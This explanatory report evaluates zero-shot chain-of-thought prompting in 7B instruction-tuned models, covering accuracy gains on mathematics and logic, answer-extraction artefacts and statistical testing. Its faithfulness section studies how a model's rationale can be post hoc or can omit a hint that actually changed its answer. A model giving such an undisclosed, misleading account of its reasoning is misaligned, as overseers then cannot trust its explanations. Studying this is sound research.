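# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting in 7B instruction-tuned language models: accuracy gains and the reliability of rationales

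## What zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting is and how it is judged

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to reason step by step before it answers a question, without giving it any worked examples. "Zero-shot" refers to the lack of examples (a "few-shot" prompt includes some), and "chain of thought" refers to the reasoning text, also called a rationale. The method dates from 2022, when researchers tried it mainly on models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

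Researchers now use the same prompt with much smaller models. In this report, "7B model" means a model with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters that its developer has published for anyone to download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers can run these models on modest hardware and rewrite their output partway through generation, so they can test whether a rationale makes a correct answer more likely and whether it has much to do with how the model reached that answer.

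### One question, three prompts

An experimenter can pose this invented question in three forms: "A bakery makes 7 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls remain?"

| Form | Words added to the question | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer demanded | "Reply with the number only." | "34", or a wrong number such as "36" |
| Plain question | None | Often a short calculation, then "34" |
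| Step by step | "Let's think step by step." | "7 trays of 12 rolls make 84 rolls. 84 − 50 = 34. The answer is 34." |

The plain question is a poor baseline because many current models write out steps without being asked. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) compared three similar instructions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the instruction specified only how the response should end, the model still reasoned in 96% of responses, with a median length of 277 tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with 284 for the explicit step-by-step request. Accuracy was 46% when the instruction forbade reasoning and between 73% and 87% for the other two instructions, depending on how the experimenters let the model fill in its text. The paper tested a diffusion language model, which does not have to write from left to right, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary 7B models,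 but the problem with the baseline does. For such models, comparing the plain question with a step-by-step request compares reasoning with reasoning, so the accuracy gain from a rationale should be measured against direct answering.

### Why written steps can help

An ordinary language model produces one token at a time. From all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. The network has a fixed number of layers, so each token gets roughly the same amount of computation, whether it is a comma or the solution to a three-step problem.

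When the model answers directly, it samples "34" from P(answer | question) and must do both the multiplication and the subtraction within one or two passes through the network. When it writes a rationale first, it samples the answer from P(answer | question, rationale). The intermediate result, 84, is then in the text, where later passes can use it, so the text serves as a kind of working memory. Each extra token also adds another pass.

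Extra passes alone do not seem to be enough to raise accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the few-shot version of the method, reports a test of this on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Worked examples with reasoning raised its GSM8K accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. When the model was instead prompted to write dots before the answer, one for each character in the needed equation, accuracy was 6.4%. With the reasoning placed after the answer, it was 6.1%. So the steps helped only when they contained reasoning and came before the answer. These results are averages for one large model that had examples to copy, and they do not show what a 7B model does on a given question. The mechanism does not force the model to use what it has written. The pass that produces the answer can read 84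 from the rationale, or ignore the rationale and work from the question.

The model also has to treat the prompt as an instruction. A base model, trained only to continue text, may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described an early method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture and tested it on types of task excluded from the training. The model improved on most of these unseen tasks, but models of 8 billion parameters and below got worse. They suggested that the training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. Later work has nonetheless used small instruction-tuned models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025)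 used only instruction-tuned models, after base models in preliminary tests had repeated themselves or ignored the instructions.

### The 2022 results

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) made "Let's think step by step" a standard prompt. Its procedure prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the question followed by the phrase, and the model continues with a rationale. The second prompt repeats all of this text and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and software extracts the number. The comparison condition puts "The answer (arabic numerals) is" straight after the question to prompt the model to answer directly.

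The main model tested was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model whose size OpenAI had not published. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. Accuracy on MultiArith was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as with direct answering.

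Size mattered most of all. The same study ran the comparison across models from several developers:

| Model | Test | Direct answering (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | MultiArith | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | MultiArith | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3, 175B | MultiArith | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| PaLM, 8B | GSM8K | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| PaLM, 62B | GSM8K | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| PaLM, 540B | GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 |

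For the 8B version of PaLM, a Google model, the difference is about four questions out of 1,319. Wei, Wang and colleagues reported worse results for few-shot prompting, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 4.0% to 2.4% for the 6.7B GPT-3 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for an 8B LaMDA. They concluded that gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters and described the rationales of smaller models as "fluent but illogical".

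But in their own tables, PaLM 8B rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith with worked examples. They also noticed that small models often gave no final answer that software could read, so part of the deficit may have been due to formatting. A model that solves 2% of the problems under either prompt is also a poor test of the prompt. Results from later 7B models overturned the conclusion for mathematics. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which covered 14 models and 20 datasets, the consistent gains were in mathematics and other symbolic reasoning.

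### Reading the answer off the text

A rationale ends in free text, from which a program has to extract the answer, and the wording that introduces the answer can create or remove an apparent gain. StrategyQA, another of the 2022 test sets, asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts. When Kojima and colleagues ended the direct prompt with "The answer (Yes or No) is", accuracy was 12.7%; with "The answer is", it was 54.3%. The first score is far below guessing, so most of those failures were probably outputs in which the program found no usable "yes" or "no". Step-by-step prompting scored 54.8% with the first ending and 52.3% with the second, so its apparent effect changed from a gain of 42 points to a loss of 2.

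Errors can also raise the model's score. For multiple-choice questions, the same program took the first capital letter it found as the answer. When asked what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity, the model concluded that the answer was "A, B, C, D, or E", and the program marked it correct because the right option was A.

Current studies use other rules. For mathematics, *Token Signature* (2025) takes the last number in the output as the answer. For multiple choice, it adds the words "So the best answer letter choice is" after the rationale and reads the letter that follows. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tells the model to put its final answer inside a LaTeX box. Each rule can fail in a different way. For example, if the bakery rationale ends with "34 rolls remain, enough for 2 days", a last-number rule records 2. Length limits can also cut off a long rationale before it reaches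 an answer, which cannot happen to a one-word reply. Such cutoffs occurred in the 2022 experiments, where most models were limited to 128 tokens per response.

### Repaired and broken items

Suppose the extraction works. Each test item then has two outcomes, right or wrong under direct answering and right or wrong with a rationale, and only the items that change matter for the gain. Let *b* be the number that the rationale repairs (wrong before, right after), *c* the number that it breaks (right before, wrong after) and *n* the number of items. Then

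accuracy gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

usually given in percentage points.

Broken items, which a model answers correctly when it answers directly but incorrectly when it writes a rationale, do occur. When text-davinci-002 was asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be and had to answer immediately, it correctly chose "child's room". When it wrote a rationale first, it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house and chose "house". Among 7B-class models, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) prints two questions on which Llama 3.1 8B reaches a wrong answer through its reasoning.

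In an invented example, a model answers the same 200 items directly and with step-by-step prompting. It gets 110 right (55%) when answering directly and 122 (61%) with step-by-step prompting. With the rationale, 30 wrong answers became right, 18 right answers became wrong, and the other 152 did not change in correctness. The gain is (30 − 18) / 200 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Is that more than luck? If rationales made no difference on average, each of the 48 changed items would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired outcomes of this kind, measures how far the split departs from even:

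(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 18)² / 48 = 144 / 48 = 3.0.

A value of 3.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so chance alone would give a split at least this uneven about one time in twelve. An exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of about 0.11. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 6-point gain could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to almost 13 points. With the same proportions in 400 items, the statistic would be 6.0 and the p-value about 0.014.

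The totals alone, 55% and 61%, do not show how many items the rationales repaired or broke, or whether the gain is statistically significant. Rationales that repaired 12 items and broke none would also gain 6 points on 200 items, but the test statistic would be 12, far beyond what chance plausibly explains. They would also be much safer to use. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases when a paper reports only the two accuracies, although this hardly matters for very large effects. The 30-point gain on GSM8K in 2022 would be statistically significant even if rationales had broken every item that direct answering got right.

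### Reliance, disclosure and soundness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what actually produced the answer, and accuracy does not measure it. Researchers use the term for two separate properties, and readers often confuse both with a third, the quality of the reasoning.

An answer relies on the rationale if changing the rationale's content changes the answer. In the bakery example, an experimenter could change the model's line "7 trays of 12 rolls make 84 rolls" to say 94 and let the model continue. If the model ends with 44, the answer relied on that step. If it still ends with 34, the answer may have been determined before the model wrote the rationale, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. The model may also have recomputed 84 from the question without writing it down, so a good experiment has to distinguish these two possibilities. Every line of the original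 rationale was correct, so the rationale is sound even if the answer did not rely on it.

A rationale passes the test of disclosure if it mentions an influence that was shown to have changed the answer. For example, a model picks option C on a physics question. When the experimenter adds the line "I think it's A, but I'm not sure", the model picks A and gives a rationale about friction that doesn't mention the hint. This rationale fails the test of disclosure, but it may still pass the test of reliance. If the experimenter replaces it with an argument for C, the model may well go back to C, which would suggest that the hint shaped the argument and the argument shaped the answer.

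A rationale is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, regardless of what caused the answer. Suppose a model, asked whether 91 is prime, writes "91 is divisible by 3, so it is not prime" and answers no. The answer is right, since 91 is 7 times 13, but the rationale is unsound because 91 is not divisible by 3. If the experimenter changes the step to "91 has no divisors except 1 and itself" and the answer changes to yes, the model relied on its unsound reasoning.

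Kojima and colleagues found such cases in real output when they read 50 rationales that had led text-davinci-002 to correct MultiArith answers. Three of the rationales contained incorrect reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues give an example from LaMDA, in which a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go indoors, and the question is how many remain. The model works out that each group has 12 penguins and answers 12 without subtracting the two groups from 36, but 12 is also the number that remain. Wei, Wang and colleagues expected such luck to be rarer with free numerical answers than with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which have only a few possible answers.

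## Written steps against direct answers on twenty datasets

Written steps make 7B models much more accurate at mathematics, somewhat more accurate at formal logic, and hardly more accurate at anything else. Zayne Sprague and colleagues found this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which tested 14 models on 20 datasets with two zero-shot prompts. One prompt asked for the answer alone ("Only write the answer", followed by the required format). The other asked the model to explain its reasoning first, and for the open models the researchers also began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". They used greedy decoding throughout.

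They also recorded how far into each response the answer began, to check that the direct prompt suppressed the reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, the answer began after an average of 27 characters with the direct prompt and 845 with the step-by-step prompt. The comparison therefore avoids using a plain question as a weak baseline.

The table covers five of the 7B models and gives accuracy in percent, first with direct answering and then with written steps.

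| Category | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.3 → 17.2 | 10.9 → 28.9 | 16.0 → 47.8 | 15.9 → 53.5 | 18.5 → 50.5 |
| Symbolic | 22.4 → 35.4 | 41.8 → 45.0 | 34.8 → 51.6 | 43.8 → 52.3 | 46.7 → 55.8 |
| Knowledge | 44.1 → 46.6 | 62.0 → 64.5 | 70.1 → 74.1 | 65.2 → 71.3 | 74.9 → 76.9 |
| Commonsense | 51.4 → 50.9 | 58.3 → 61.8 | 72.9 → 73.4 | 64.0 → 66.1 | 75.0 → 76.1 |
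| Soft reasoning | 37.2 → 37.6 | 48.6 → 49.7 | 55.0 → 56.2 | 54.4 → 49.4 | 58.2 → 60.5 |

"Symbolic" covers formal logic and tasks that a short program could solve. "Soft reasoning" covers problems in ordinary language that require more than a simple inference, such as law school admission test questions and short murder mysteries.

The published literature shows a similar pattern. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 conference papers, covering both models of many sizes and prompts with and without worked examples. Writing out steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

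The category figures are unweighted averages over datasets, and some of them obscure important details. Four of the six scores in the "symbolic" average come from one benchmark, ContextHub, whose direct-answer scores are hard to interpret. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages apply to an older generation of small models.

### Mathematics

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
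|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 → 29.6 | 10.2 → 59.2 | 18.5 → 85.4 | 20.7 → 87.9 | 24.9 → 89.2 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 1.8 → 6.7 | 3.0 → 21.0 | 6.0 → 34.4 | 5.0 → 48.4 | 8.8 → 40.9 |
| MATH | 4.0 → 4.2 | 6.1 → 12.4 | 13.8 → 47.2 | 13.3 → 53.7 | 19.1 → 45.6 |
| GPQA | 24.3 → 28.3 | 24.3 → 23.0 | 25.9 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 24.1 | 21.2 → 26.3 |

GSM8K-Hard contains the GSM8K word problems with larger numbers, MATH contains harder problems up to competition level, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options. The three strongest models gained more than 60 points on GSM8K, which is far too large a gain to be luck or a quirk of answer extraction.

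Llama 2 7B gained 22.7 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MATH, where it was almost always wrong under both prompts. Written steps help only if the model can get most of them right, which also fits the flat results of the small models of 2022. The GPQA results are consistent with this too, since every score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Counting GPQA as mathematics lowers the category average, and without it Llama 3.1 8B's gain in mathematics would be about 43 points instead of 32.

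Part of these gains may reflect how developers trained the models. Sprague and colleagues point out that models such as Llama 3.1 reason step by step on suitable problems by default because they are now trained to. The direct prompt forbids this, so the 67-point gain on GSM8K also reflects how badly the model does when it can't answer the way it was trained to. A model trained to answer at once might score higher than 18.5%.

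### The equals sign

MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam that mixes mathematics with subjects such as law and medicine. Writing out steps raised scores slightly for every 7B model. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words in each question and response, where steps would help. The classifier's results led them to find that the presence of "=" in the question or the model's written reasoning predicted this just as well.

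They then split the gain between items with an equals sign, which made up about a tenth of the exam, and all other items. The two parts add up to the total, apart from rounding.

| Model | Total gain on MMLU (points) | From items with "=" | From all other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
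| Gemma 2 9B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, just over half of the accuracy gain came from a tenth of the items. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on those items and about 3 points on the rest. The model's scores by subject are consistent with this, with accuracy on elementary mathematics rising from 46.8% to 88.4%.

The paper's headline figure is that up to 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from items with an equals sign, but this is for Llama 3.1 70B. The share varies much more among the 7B models. Qwen 2 7B gained only on these items, whereas Llama 2 7B got nine tenths of its gain from other items. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation, the share varies less, from 51% to 98% across the five models.

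Nobody can use the feature to decide in advance whether to ask for steps, because it includes the text the model wrote. The step-by-step prompt also influences how the feature sorts items. If a model fails to set up an equation it needed, the item may be placed in the "other" group and make steps look less useful there.

### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem means turning the story into a calculation (planning) and then carrying it out (execution). For the bakery problem, the plan could be two lines of Python, `rolls = 7 * 12` and `left = rolls - 50`. Executing them gives 84 and then 34.

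Sprague and colleagues separated the two by having models write such a program first. The model then had to state the result immediately in one condition and work through the program step by step in another, while in a third a Python interpreter ran the program. All the prompts contained worked examples, so the results are few-shot, but these models' plain few-shot scores on GSM8K were close to their zero-shot scores.

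| Method | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, GSM8K-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5 | 20.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 10.6 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Plan, then written steps | 45.0 | 78.7 | 18.7 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary written steps | 56.2 | 86.4 | 20.3 | 32.4 |
| Plan, then Python | 59.8 | 80.3 | 44.2 | 57.9 |

Writing a plan alone did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B wrote programs that gave the right answer 80.3% of the time when Python ran them, but it scored only 19.6% when it had to state the result itself immediately after writing a program. If the programs were about equally good in both conditions, the model wrote a correct program but gave the wrong result on roughly 60% of the problems. Written steps closed almost all of the gap between the two scores, which is good evidence that the steps serve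 as working memory.

The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting is a poor substitute for a proper solver. On GSM8K-Hard, having a Python interpreter run the model's program beat written steps by 24 to 26 points. But on ordinary GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B did better with written steps (86.4%) than with a program run in Python (80.3%). When the numbers are small, the model makes few arithmetic mistakes, so having to express the problem as a program loses more accuracy than the interpreter gains.

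Python should compute correctly with the larger numbers in GSM8K-Hard, yet Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with the interpreter still dropped by 22 points. The model may have seen the original problems during training (contamination) and so written better programs for them. Sprague and colleagues included the harder set partly to guard against this. But replacing the numbers can also make a sensible story absurd, which could confuse the model even if it had memorised nothing, so the drop does not prove contamination.

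### Formal logic

The logic results come mainly from two benchmarks. Each FOLIO problem gives premises in English and a conclusion to label as true, false or unknown. *Disentangling Logic* (2024) introduced ContextHub to separate reasoning ability from the effect of subject matter. ContextHub problems start from formal templates, which *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) says are filled with content from 11 domains, such as health and technology, or with meaningless strings of letters.

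ContextHub has deductive questions, which go from causes to consequences, and abductive questions, which go from consequences to causes. For example, given the invented rule "If it rained or the sprinkler ran, the grass is wet," a deductive question might state that it did not rain and ask whether the grass is wet. The answer is "N/A", because the sprinkler may have run. An abductive question might state that the grass is dry and ask whether it rained. The answer is "False".

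| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 33.0 → 36.5 | 41.9 → 50.7 | 56.7 → 58.6 | 51.2 → 60.6 | 55.7 → 66.0 |
| ContextHub, deductive, level 1 | 8.3 → 47.7 | 67.3 → 50.3 | 23.3 → 50.7 | 43.3 → 59.3 | 39.2 → 56.3 |
| ContextHub, deductive, level 2 | 12.6 → 34.8 | 55.1 → 48.8 | 21.5 → 52.8 | 39.8 → 51.3 | 43.0 → 50.0 |
| ContextHub, abductive, level 1 | 16.4 → 29.4 | 25.8 → 46.9 | 24.2 → 43.6 | 47.5 → 52.2 | 58.9 → 61.9 |

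On the abductive questions of level 2, which are harder, the five models gained between 2 and 9 points.

Every model improved on FOLIO with written steps, but the test is small. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 203 questions, so Llama 3.1 8B's gain would be only four questions. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored lower with steps (56.7%) than with direct answers (59.6%). The gains of 9 to 10 points for Mistral, Qwen and Gemma are more convincing, although the researchers did not report a significance test for the symbolic datasets.

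The ContextHub gains look more impressive partly because some of the direct-answer scores were below chance. With three possible labels, random guessing would score about 33%, and would rarely score below 28% even on a set of only 360 questions. Llama 2 7B scored 8.3% on the easier deductive questions and Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.3%. These models were making a systematic error, and most of their gain came from eliminating it.

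The extraction program found an answer in every direct response that Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave on ContextHub, so unreadable output does not explain the result.

The more likely cause is answer bias, a tendency to give the same label whatever the question. But *Reforming the Mechanism* describes ContextHub as balanced across the three labels, and a model that always gave one label would score about 33% on a balanced test, not 8.3%. To score that low, a model would have to mix up the labels, for instance by answering "True" where "N/A" was correct and "False" where "True" was.

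Another possibility is that the labels on the easier deductive questions were unevenly distributed and that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each kept repeating a different one. Their direct-answer scores add up to 98.9%, which is about what one would expect in that case. Mistral's 67.3% would then mean that the label it repeated was the most common. This is speculation and conflicts with the description of the benchmark as balanced, but Mistral's score needs explaining. It is the highest that any of the 14 models reached on these questions under either prompt, ahead of GPT-4o's 59.3% with written steps, and it is hard to believe that Mistral 7B, answering directly, is better at logic than GPT-4o.

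Sprague and colleagues have published the models' outputs, so counting the labels would show which explanation is right. The answer also affects how to interpret the scores of models other than Llama 2. Step-by-step scores of around 50% show some ability if the test is balanced, but if two thirds of the correct answers are "N/A", they are worse than always answering "N/A".

Leaving ContextHub out gives a safer estimate of the logic gain. The symbolic category then consists of FOLIO and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and algorithmic puzzles. Averaged over these two, written steps added 9.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.2 for Qwen 2 7B, 9.1 for Gemma 2 9B and 6.5 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 7B, the gain shrinks from 13.0 points to 0.7, so its apparent benefit came almost entirely from ContextHub. The four better models do seem to benefit from writing out their reasoning on logic problems.

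The planning experiment also suggests that written steps help by correcting a bias in the model's answers. In the logic version, the plan is a set of formulas and the solver is Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can be true together. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0% on the easier deductive questions when it answered directly. Writing the formulas and then answering immediately raised this to 55.8%. Ordinary written steps reached 73.0%, and passing the formulas to Z3 reached 84.2%. The plan alone had added nothing in arithmetic, but here it produced about two thirds of the gain from written steps. The formulas may make the logic easier to process, or writing anything relevant before the answer may be enough to keep the model from defaulting to a habitual label.

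Z3 did not help on FOLIO. It could not run 28.6% of the formulas from Llama 3.1 8B or 46.8% of those from Mistral 7B, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random guess. Llama scored 54.2% with Z3, compared with 59.6% when it answered directly. If a third of the guesses were right, Llama's formulas that did run gave the correct answer about 63% of the time. Z3 executes formulas perfectly, so the remaining errors come from translating the English into logic, which a 7B model still has to do itself.

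### Where steps lower accuracy

On several datasets, some of the 7B models scored lower with written steps than without them.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54.6 → 49.4 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 74.9 → 68.5 | 79.0 → 78.5 | 80.1 → 79.2 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 36.4 → 31.2 | 61.0 → 61.7 | 68.8 → 71.0 | 66.5 → 61.0 | 78.1 → 75.1 |
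| LSAT, logical reasoning | 33.5 → 29.4 | 47.8 → 44.1 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 58.4 → 50.6 | 67.6 → 64.9 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 17.4 → 17.0 | 19.1 → 21.7 | 26.1 → 20.4 | 23.9 → 27.0 | 23.0 → 24.8 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 37.2 → 34.8 | 46.8 → 38.8 | 48.0 → 44.0 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 44.8 → 47.2 |

The analytical questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, are scheduling puzzles with five options. Guessing gives 20%, so the changes in that row are weak evidence of any effect. The team allocation task is to assign people to jobs based on a story about them.

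Some of these losses are probably due to formatting. The main results appear to count a response as wrong if the extraction program could not find an answer in it. On MMLU Pro, the program found no answer in 13.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's step-by-step responses, and the main results show a gain of 6.8 points. The gain was 12.4 points in the equals-sign analysis, which left out responses without an extractable answer.

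The same model's loss on CommonsenseQA may also have this cause. The program could not read 8.6% of its step-by-step responses and 1.1% of its direct ones. Dividing each score by the share of readable responses gives about 75% with steps and 76% without, so nearly all of the 6.4-point loss disappears. For Qwen 2 7B on LSAT reading comprehension, the same correction reduces the loss from 5.5 points to about 1.

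This correction favors written steps, because a response without a readable answer may well come from a question the model could not work through. But it can also reduce the measured gain from steps. Gemma 2 9B seems to gain 7.3 points from steps on StrategyQA, but 11.7% of its direct answers were unreadable. After the correction, it does slightly better without steps. Qwen 2 7B's gain of 8.6 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, also disappears after the correction. Outside mathematics, the extraction program can therefore create or remove differences of 5 to 10 points, even though the researchers had adjusted their prompts and programs to keep unreadable answers rare.

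Other losses remain after the correction. Qwen 2 7B still loses about 7 points on LSAT logical reasoning, and both Mistral 7B and Qwen 2 7B lose about 7 on team allocation. The team allocation percentages fit a set of 250 questions, so Qwen's loss there amounts to 19 questions. The totals alone do not show whether this loss is more than chance. Sprague and colleagues did test improvements for significance on the 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, using a strict threshold to account for the many comparisons. Only 59 of the 182 model-dataset combinations showed a significant gain, and 26 of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro.

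About 60% of Qwen 2 7B's drop in the soft reasoning category, from 54.4% to 49.4%, comes from BiGGen Bench, where the model writes a free response and GPT-4o mini grades it. In this test the "steps" were a plan for the response, and the grader did not see the plan. Qwen's share of good grades fell from 69.9% to 46.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely moved. Without this dataset, Qwen's category average falls by only 2.3 points. Something went wrong when Qwen planned its responses, which is a different problem from reasoning to a wrong answer.

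The idea that steps mainly help with execution explains why they do little for commonsense questions, where there is nothing to calculate, but not why they would do harm. One explanation comes from reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before answering. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested such models on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a person in a story knows or believes, and found that longer reasoning went together with more failures. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra text caused some of the failures and that the correlation isn't only due to harder questions producing longer reasoning.

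The same paper describes a shortcut in which the model starts from the answer options and tries to justify one. Making the model reason to a conclusion before comparing it with the options helped it avoid wrong ones. The LSAT questions also have carefully written wrong options, so the shortcut could explain Qwen's losses there, though nobody has shown this for the 7B models.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting also lowered accuracy on certain tasks that the model has to learn from examples in the prompt. Because that setting is few-shot, the result is weaker evidence about zero-shot prompting.

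## What the phrase “think step by step” adds to models that already reason in steps

The phrase "think step by step" probably adds very little for a recent 7B model working on mathematics, even though writing out steps adds a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B gained 67 points on GSM8K over a prompt that forbade reasoning, so that gain measures the value of writing out steps. A person typing a question into a chat window does not forbid reasoning, so the phrase's value to them is the improvement over asking the plain question.

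Let *D*, *Q* and *S* be a model's accuracy with direct answering, with the plain question and with the step-by-step request. Then

*S* − *D* = (*Q* − *D*) + (*S* − *Q*).

*Q* − *D* is what the model gains by reasoning unasked, and *S* − *Q* is what the phrase adds. Suppose a model scores 20% when it must answer at once (*D*), 84% on the plain question (*Q*) and 85% with the phrase (*S*). A study that uses direct answering as its baseline will correctly report a gain of 65 points, and one that uses the plain question will correctly report a gain of 1 point. If tuning had not taught the model to reason unasked, *Q* would be close to *D*, and the phrase would account for nearly all of the gain over direct answering. The phrase can also lower accuracy, for instance if it changes where the answer appears and the extraction program misses it.

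### Adding the phrase to a plain question

Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten non-reasoning models on *QuantumBench*, a benchmark of 769 questions from university courses in quantum science. Each question has eight options, and about three quarters of the questions require algebraic derivation. The models were first given only the question and options, as a baseline, and then tested again with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose for many of the models, but usually only a little. Qwen3-Max, GPT-5-chat-latest and GPT-4.1, all large commercial models, gained the most, while many older models with low scores hardly improved.

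Small gains are surprising on a test that is mostly algebra, where written steps should help most. Minami and colleagues conclude that simple prompting cannot help a model much if it lacks enough ability, which fits Llama 2 7B's flat results on MATH. But the weaker models may already have written out steps for the plain question used as the baseline, so that the phrase added nothing. A direct-answer condition would separate the two explanations, because a model that was already reasoning would score much lower if it had to answer without writing steps.

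The phrase made responses longer and more expensive, most noticeably for GPT-4.1. Minami and colleagues attribute that model's gain to its ability to process more than a million tokens, but an undergraduate problem should need only a tiny fraction of that. They list GPT-5-chat-latest among the models that gained most but later call its improvement limited, so their ranking of the gains is only a rough guide.

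Other tests on larger commercial models found no benefit, though the tasks required little calculation. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added the phrase to questions that asked GPT-4 for a score. In one experiment, GPT-4 only sometimes reasoned before giving the score. Other responses contained no reasoning or gave it after the score, too late to affect it. An explicit instruction to give reasons first fixed the order, but GPT-4's performance was still 0.15 lower than without chain-of-thought prompting. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) also found no overall gain on abstract pattern puzzles for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and the open model Alpaca-LoRA. These models are now old, and neither result is strong evidence about 7B models or mathematics.

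### Worked examples and a misread answer

If a model has already learned to reason in steps, showing it how should not help either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested this by comparing zero-shot prompts with prompts that contained worked examples. The study covered Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and Ministral 8B, with the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B for comparison. Each model answered the full GSM8K test set and 5,000 MATH problems under greedy decoding.

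Every prompt, with or without examples, contained the instruction "Please reason step by step", so the experiment measures the effect of adding examples but not the effect of the instruction itself.

The researchers first found a fault in the scoring. They had instructed the model to put its final answer in a box, but OpenCompass, the evaluation software they used, took the last number in the response. In one case the model put the correct answer, 6, in the box and the software recorded 12. Worked examples hid this fault because each ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and a model that copied this ending put its answer last. Under the faulty rule, prompts with examples consistently beat zero-shot prompts. When the researchers changed the software to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others.

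That comparison was uneven because only the zero-shot scores used the corrected rule. In the later experiments, the researchers applied it to every condition. They tested seven methods of choosing eight examples per question, and the recent models mostly scored no higher with the examples than without them. When the researchers varied the number of examples, few-shot prompting occasionally beat zero-shot prompting by about 0.2 points, or two to three GSM8K questions.

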